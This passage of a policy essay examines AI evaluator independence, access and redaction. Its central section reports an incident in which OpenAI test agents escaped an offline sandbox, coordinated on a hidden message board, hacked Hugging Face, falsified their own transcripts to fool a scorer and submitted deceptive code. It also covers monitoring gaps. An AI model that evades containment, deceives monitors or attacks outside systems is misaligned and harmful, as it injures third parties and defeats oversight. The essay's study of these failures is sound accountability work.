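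METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place because they offer deep access to a few subjects, while AAL-2 calls for a broader view of the company.

### Access without a method

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in response to Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator can open any record of an AI company's agents at work, reads 3,000 chosen at random, and finds no attempt to subvert controls. By the rule of three, up to one record in 1,000 could still contain such an attempt. To lower that figure, the evaluator would have to read more records or choose them in a better way, because permission to open every record does not lower it.

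Good access can also turn up evidence that experts cannot agree how to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a lot of confidential material, much of which Anthropic later redacted. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. An evaluator with less access might have seen fewer complications and felt more confident.

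Evaluators can leave less room for interpretation by stating in advance the claim they are testing and the findings that would count against it. Apollo's project is well placed to do this because its questions correspond to definite claims. One such claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single record of an attempt could disprove.

### Why companies hold back

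Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to work out hidden properties of a model, extract its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it. Deeper access could also expose personal information in training data or users' conversations.

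Remote access adds the risk of theft. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could, depending on what it gave access to, copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. This is one of the better arguments for having evaluators work on site, using company devices in a supervised room. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect and have read-only access to the relevant systems.

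Evaluators working on site may overhear conversations or see screens not meant for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work, logging what they open, checking what they take away, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. Some material is less sensitive in small amounts. A developer may reasonably refuse to hand over all its training tasks, but a random sample would give away much less and could still reveal tasks that reward cheating.

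Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes or reports may later become evidence in court. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessment remains voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle court orders, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would give little assurance.

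Security concerns justify conditions on access more often than they justify refusing it, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a particular refusal protects a secret or hides a problem. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason not to, and share that reason with the evaluator. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

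## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what was missed and what investigators could establish

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, is a capture-the-flag exercise in which an AI agent must use a particular known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. About 1,200 communicated with one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of parts of its production systems and copied private data and four private code repositories.

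Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the findings of an outside investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

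### From the first warning to the discovery

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to a shared internal server, the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents there |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
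| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
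| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself first, though it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier parts of the same pattern three times. Those who looked into the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI says this was not apparent to its incident response leaders in early July. It concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

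The alert on 19 July concerned agents that had begun to take over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. While investigating this activity, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, OpenAI might not have learned of its role in the attack until Hugging Face worked it out.

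A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed such incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is probably too strong for the attack itself, because the victim had already gone public and informed law enforcement, but it fairly describes the warnings in May and June. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that outsiders know about those warnings because OpenAI published them in more detail than anyone required.

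Accounts of how long the problem went unnoticed differ because they count from different events. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a week, counting from the end of the attack to 20 July. Counting from the first break-in gives nine days. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances back to late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what had happened. The first message on the board came two weeks earlier still.

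The shorter figures measure how long OpenAI was unaware of an attack on another company. The longer ones measure how long it failed to understand something its staff had partly seen, and are more worrying because OpenAI investigated, made repairs and restarted the tests during that time.

Hugging Face's own timeline starts on 9 July, two days before the break-in, because it includes the agents' preparations. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

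### Safeguards that failed or were missing

OpenAI's report describes weaknesses in several places:

- The agents had no direct internet connection, but they shared a server that they could use to get out. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about in early July, and the agents found others within two days.
- OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The test also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.
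- OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly when staff used models for coding. It did not have this monitoring in place for research tests like ExploitGym.
- The company had a response plan for AI safety incidents but no specific procedure for misbehaving models. It is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test.
- Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

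The last problem also casts doubt on the test scores. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, yet only 22% of the tasks remained unsolved. If both figures are right, models probably "solved" some tasks that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's scoring could have allowed this because it did not check how an agent got its answer.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company made that calculation knowing what it had missed. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff had let the test continue after the alert in June, and OpenAI restarted testing two days after the one in July. The company now addresses this problem more directly by expecting staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within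 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But its own review of the training records makes the behaviour look less exceptional. Training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing its surroundings when the expected tools did not work. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. The test had therefore brought out habits that the model already had, but OpenAI found these patterns only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

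### The terms of the outside investigation

The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let the three researchers in. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The investigation covered seven questions:

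1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh question. The others resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, but the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

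The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later, so the researchers could not investigate the first warnings in May or the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. In a later post quoted by Platformer, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. On that view, the week after 13 July may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face. In Tech Policy Press, the campaign group Public Citizen called for an account of what happened after Hugging Face defeated the attack and before OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI's report describes some of what happened then, but the outside researchers could not check that description.

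The investigators had unusually good records for the period they could study. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

The investigators had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the test with one condition changed. They could read the reasons agents wrote down for joining the attack, but could not test whether, for example, giving them solvable tasks would have prevented the attack.

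METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report contained over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

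### What the investigators established

Investigators who see only the records a company selects need a way to tell how much is missing. In this case, they took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, but they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to an agent in those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

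OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected with a simple text search, and the investigators found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4.7% at 95% confidence, which supports their estimate that they had the agents behind more than 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they could read a little over 90% of that activity.

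The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so they would have missed this if the investigation had ended after two days as planned. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries, such as a record of one command when a different one had run. The examples they found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

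OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system recorded it, while the investigators counted entries that were false from the start. A future investigator would have reason to worry about both problems.

The outside investigation also explained the attack better than OpenAI's report, which describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how to fool it. They were wrong about the scorer and could simply have submitted their answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore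 not have removed the main motive.

### AI agents as investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers feared their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation.

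The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, wrote analyses and selected passages for people to check. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

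The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

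A more serious worry is that the AI readers might have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them. A second reader running on the same model is a weak check on the first, as is true of other AI reviewers.

A model from another company would have been a better check, but investigators cannot always use one. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. METR and Redwood also ran into filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without filters.

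The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers did not have time to absorb much of the output from three of the 12 searches on the full set, including the search for attempts to evade security checks.

Some findings depend on the AI readers much more than others. The count of roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board is fairly solid because a plain text search identified their transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI model's classification, but a few wrong labels would change it little. Findings that something did not happen are the weakest. The AI readers found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. But a similar search for falsified records missed several cases that the researchers knew about, so the AI readers could also have missed an attempt to alert someone.

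Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both points seem right, and they suggest that future investigators will need more time and better tools.

### A good precedent or a poor substitute?

The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages the concern affected. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and in response the researchers corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

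Two critics quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, compare this arrangement with how plane crashes are investigated. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and can issue subpoenas, so it does not need an airline's consent. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body with similar powers to investigate serious AI incidents. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

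Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and responded to their complaints about missing data. As a result, the public has a more accurate explanation of the attack than OpenAI's report provides. The exercise is a good precedent for what a willing company can share, but a poor one for a company with something to hide. OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits, and the researchers could have done little except report the refusal.

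An agency with subpoena powers would solve that problem but not all the others. It would first have to find out that something had happened, and an incident inside an AI company, unlike a plane crash, may leave no trace outside it. The agency would also face the same mass of records and need people who can interpret them. Arnold and Llerena allow for this by proposing that it work with outside experts such as METR.

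On 30 July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the incident, MeriTalk reported. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was leading a Senate investigation. By November, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were also looking into the incident, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

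Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents rather than management's decisions may build the company's defence for it. The outside investigation was open to this objection, since all seven of its questions concerned the models or the test. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of the early signals to a separate review. Neither report explains why on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could safely continue, or why OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July.

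## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack only for as long as OpenAI let them, and most external evaluators depend on the developer in a similar way. The developer picks them, helps set the scope, decides whether to invite them back and sometimes pays them.

The hope of being invited back can distort an evaluator's findings without anyone lying. Evaluators constantly make choices that have no clearly right answer, such as how long to keep trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model, or whether to call a weakness serious. These choices can change the result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. An evaluator who wants more work from the company may settle each choice slightly in its favour and be able to defend every one.

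The company's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each estimate a risk, and their estimates follow a bell curve around the true value. On average, the lowest of the five will be 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. A company can't see the estimates before it chooses, but it can read the evaluators' earlier reports and learn who tends to be lenient.

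A narrow scope can have a similar effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can judge the argument fairly but may never learn about anything the company left out.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on dependence comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

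- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to how accurate those checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For particulates (airborne dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the repeat readings. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters, presumably because an honest report now exposed them to penalties.

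Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the new rules must have caused the difference. But they introduced the rules together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from that of the repeat readings.

This matters for AI because repeat checks are often impossible. An engineer can return to the same chimney and take another reading, but if METR decides that the evidence in a risk report doesn't support the report's conclusion, a second reviewer may honestly disagree, and there is no true value to check either judgment against. Paying auditors for accuracy would make no sense in such cases. It could work for the parts of an audit that others can repeat, such as measuring a test score or the share of planted attacks that a monitor catches, provided that the developer keeps the records and the version of the model that was audited.

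Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, a regulator that could punish plants, and enough auditors to assign at random. AI has few of these. The auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers on a large scale, and nobody has documented anything like that among AI evaluators. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in AI.

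### Money

METR refuses payment from frontier developers and is funded by donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that free use is worth as much as cash, since model use is the main thing the companies sell. The objection is fair, but METR could now afford to pay for that use, so getting it free probably gives the companies little influence over METR.

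Gyges also traces the donations to their source. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to go to METR but admits to having no proof. The account doesn't show that a donor influenced a finding, but it does show that an auditor can refuse a company's money and still be funded indirectly by the company's investors.

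Transluce publishes funding figures that help readers judge its independence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and because the larger share came from a competitor's employees, any pressure might be to judge OpenAI more harshly.

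Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is in a similar position because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) uses this case to criticise AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but if a competitor owns a stake, the evaluator only has to disclose it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

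Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although its announcement said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

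Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and under an earlier partnership the two companies promote Claude for finance, life sciences and public services. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own business. The United States faced a similar problem with financial auditors. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, it barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

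### Access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public. For a group like METR, losing that permission could be worse than losing a client, because its most valuable work depends on this access and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 offers no solution to this problem.

The Hugging Face investigators admitted that they had future invitations in mind when they made some judgement calls, which is the clearest evidence that access affects findings. They had refused payment, which is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but this had not removed the pressure.

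A company can use its power to choose the auditor without threatening anyone. It can praise an evaluation and still choose someone else for the next one. An outsider would struggle to tell whether it did so because the work was poor or because the conclusions were unwelcome.

### Jobs and friends

While METR was assessing Anthropic for its November 2026 report on research acceleration, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" under simultaneous employment on its AEF-1 checklist, because the question covers only people who work for the company at the time. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. By that standard, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* should also have mentioned that one contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it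 assessed.

The job talks are more worrying than the past employment. A former employee may still feel loyal to the company or own shares in it, but may also have left because of disagreements and know where to look. Someone negotiating a salary with the company has a reason to please it now. Disclosure lets readers discount the report, but they can't tell by how much, so it would have been better to take that person off the assessment. Banking is stricter about this too, as US law bars a senior examiner of a bank from taking a job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

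Personal ties between evaluators and developers are harder to regulate. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the suggestion that the investigator was examining a spouse's organisation, but perhaps not the broader worry that a small circle of people moves between evaluators and developers.

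Social ties probably do most of their harm through trust. An evaluator who has known an engineer for ten years may accept an explanation without asking for the log that would confirm it. But an engineer may also tell a friend about a problem that no document mentions. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials defend the overlap by saying that the field has always been small and that people from frontier labs know best how to test the models. That is a good reason to have some of them on a team, but a weaker reason to let them judge their friends' work without anyone else checking it.

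### The bank examiner comparison

When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Like those supervisors, an evaluator inside Anthropic can follow a problem over months and notice things that nobody thought to report.

US bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They can demand records, and their agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. The bank cannot dismiss them. Some agencies are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them after a bad report. Gyges is right about this difference in authority but overstates it in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, which takes a prosecutor and a court.

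Even examiners with all these powers can fail to use them. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments and frightened depositors withdrew their money. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, reviewed its own conduct and reported the following month that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noticed problems with how it managed interest-rate risk in several examinations, but were still preparing to downgrade its rating at that point.

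The supervisors were independent of the bank but still acted slowly. An evaluator at an AI company could be just as slow, and if the company ignored a finding, the evaluator could not order it to act.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, because it can publish its conclusions, subject to redaction. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not read about the 31 open problems. Publishing is the main source of influence for an evaluator without legal powers, so the terms of publication matter more than they would for a regulator.

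### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges's answer is no, because of METR's ties, its lack of authority and its small size. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

The evaluator METR recently raised about $2 million per employee, so a lack of money is probably not what keeps it small. It needs people who understand frontier models well enough to question the people who build them, and those it needs can usually earn far more at a developer. A well-funded evaluator can therefore be short of staff for years. Consulting firms such as Accenture can supply more people, but they often have other business with the developers.

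There are reasonable replies to parts of this criticism. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic where a captured evaluator could easily have agreed, including on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which the company's own staff are supposed to know best. Anthropic maintained in its August risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

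This reply is only partly convincing. In its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has repeatedly criticised the evidence but accepted the conclusion that risk was low each time. One would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if a friendly evaluator was objecting to details. Readers who can't see the underlying evidence have no good way to tell these explanations apart, so a conflict of interest does damage even when the evaluator's judgement is sound.

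METR's defenders can also point out that it has not claimed the role Amodei gave it. In its earlier post about its role, METR denied that it was trying to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability" and said its priority was developing the science of evaluations. Gyges's argument is therefore strongest against the comparison with bank regulators, and the complaint about METR is that it did not publicly reject that comparison. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would be cheap, and outsiders would learn more from it than from further assurances by METR.

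### The Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how companies should embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators. Under its conditions on independence, an evaluator must:

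- not be owned or governed by a frontier developer;
- have no other significant commercial business with one;
- accept no payment that depends on its findings;
- keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm could meet those criteria because losing Anthropic's business would not ruin it, but it could still have plenty of reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

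The signatories also say that companies should not retaliate against evaluators, through lawsuits or other means, for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. They want evaluators to have funding that they can be confident will continue after a bad report. A contract can easily include protection against lawsuits, but protecting evaluators from being quietly replaced is harder because a company that declines to renew an agreement can always give another reason.

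The letter allows developers to pay evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This is realistic, but the plants in Gujarat didn't need to make payment conditional on a clean report, because auditors could work out that clean reports would get them hired again.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Pooled funding is the easiest change to make. Developers would pay into a common fund under a formula, and someone else would pay the evaluators from it. This would stop a company from rewarding a favourable report with a larger fee, but the company could still choose which evaluator to give access to. The change would make little difference to METR, which already refuses fees.

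If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could no longer choose their own. The law setting this up would also have to guarantee access, because otherwise a company could accept the assigned evaluator and then show it very little. The shortage of evaluators is a serious obstacle. If only three organisations can do a particular assessment and two have ties to the developer, picking one at random does little to make the assessment independent. A regulator might do better to begin with narrower jobs that more people can do, such as repeating a developer's tests or checking who has access to the model weights.

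Rotation limits friendship and familiarity between auditors and the company. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit has to hand over after five years. Five years is a very long time at an AI developer, but with much shorter terms each new team would spend a large part of its stay learning how the company's systems work. Evaluators also have less reason to worry about keeping the company's business if they know the contract cannot be renewed, provided they don't expect to need the same company's permission for a later project.

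With several evaluators, a company would have to please all of them, and the Forum's signatories want evaluators to be free to report where they disagree. But evaluators with the same donors and friends may make the same mistakes, and they can only check each other's findings if they examine the same thing. OpenAI's four assessors have separate subjects, so none of them can contradict another on most questions. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would avoid reviewers being too friendly with the developer. Curi reported that some people think competition between the labs makes such reviews unlikely. A rival would also have an interest in finding fault and learning secrets.

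Assignment with guaranteed access would probably do the most to make evaluators independent, because they can raise money elsewhere but still need the developer to give them access. Until a law provides this, a developer could give up some of its power by contract. It could appoint an evaluator for a fixed term of, say, two years, deposit the fee with a third party at the start, and agree that the arrangement can end early only if an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct.

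## What gets published and what is redacted

Even an evaluator the developer can't dismiss may be unable to show the public much, because much of the evidence is confidential, some of it rightly. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for far more openness than most companies now allow, but it accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Each of these reasons justifies redacting only some kinds of findings.

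### What each reason can justify

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If an evaluator finds a tool that a company's monitoring ignores, naming it in a report would tell intruders how to avoid detection until the company repaired the gap. A future model might also learn this if the report ended up in its training data. The company can fairly withhold the method, but this doesn't justify hiding that the gap was serious, how long it was open or whether the repair worked. The reason for withholding the method also ends once the gap is repaired. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

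Details of biological weapons are still dangerous after 90 days. If a model helped testers past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, a report that described the step and printed the model's answer could help a criminal past it too. Readers usually need to know only how many people took part, what training they had, and how much more often those with the model succeeded than those without it. Evaluators also keep test questions secret because a model that has trained on them can pass without having the ability being tested.

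Privacy can justify withholding customers' conversations but seldom justifies withholding counts. OpenAI reported its models' calculator hacking as a rate per 100,000 replies, which identified nobody. A count can still identify a customer if it is specific enough, such as a report that an agent deleted the records of one hospital in a small country.

Trade secrets are the broadest reason for redaction and the easiest to abuse. A company can suffer a real loss if a competitor reads a few paragraphs and copies a training method that took a year to develop. But almost anything inside a company has some commercial value, so almost any finding can qualify as a trade secret. As with a refusal of access, readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

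### Where trade secrets and evidence of risk overlap

What developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, and this leads to arguments and redactions, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The overlap is largest in three areas:

- **Training.** An evaluator needs to know what training rewarded before deciding how far to trust a model's chain of thought. The same information would help a rival train a better model.
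- **Computing power.** If a company's models suddenly improve faster, the cause may be more computing power or AI that does research. Figures on computing power help to separate the two, but they also reveal what the company can afford and where it is placing its bets.
- **Internal progress.** Scores for unreleased models show how close a developer is to a dangerous threshold. They also warn competitors what it will sell next.

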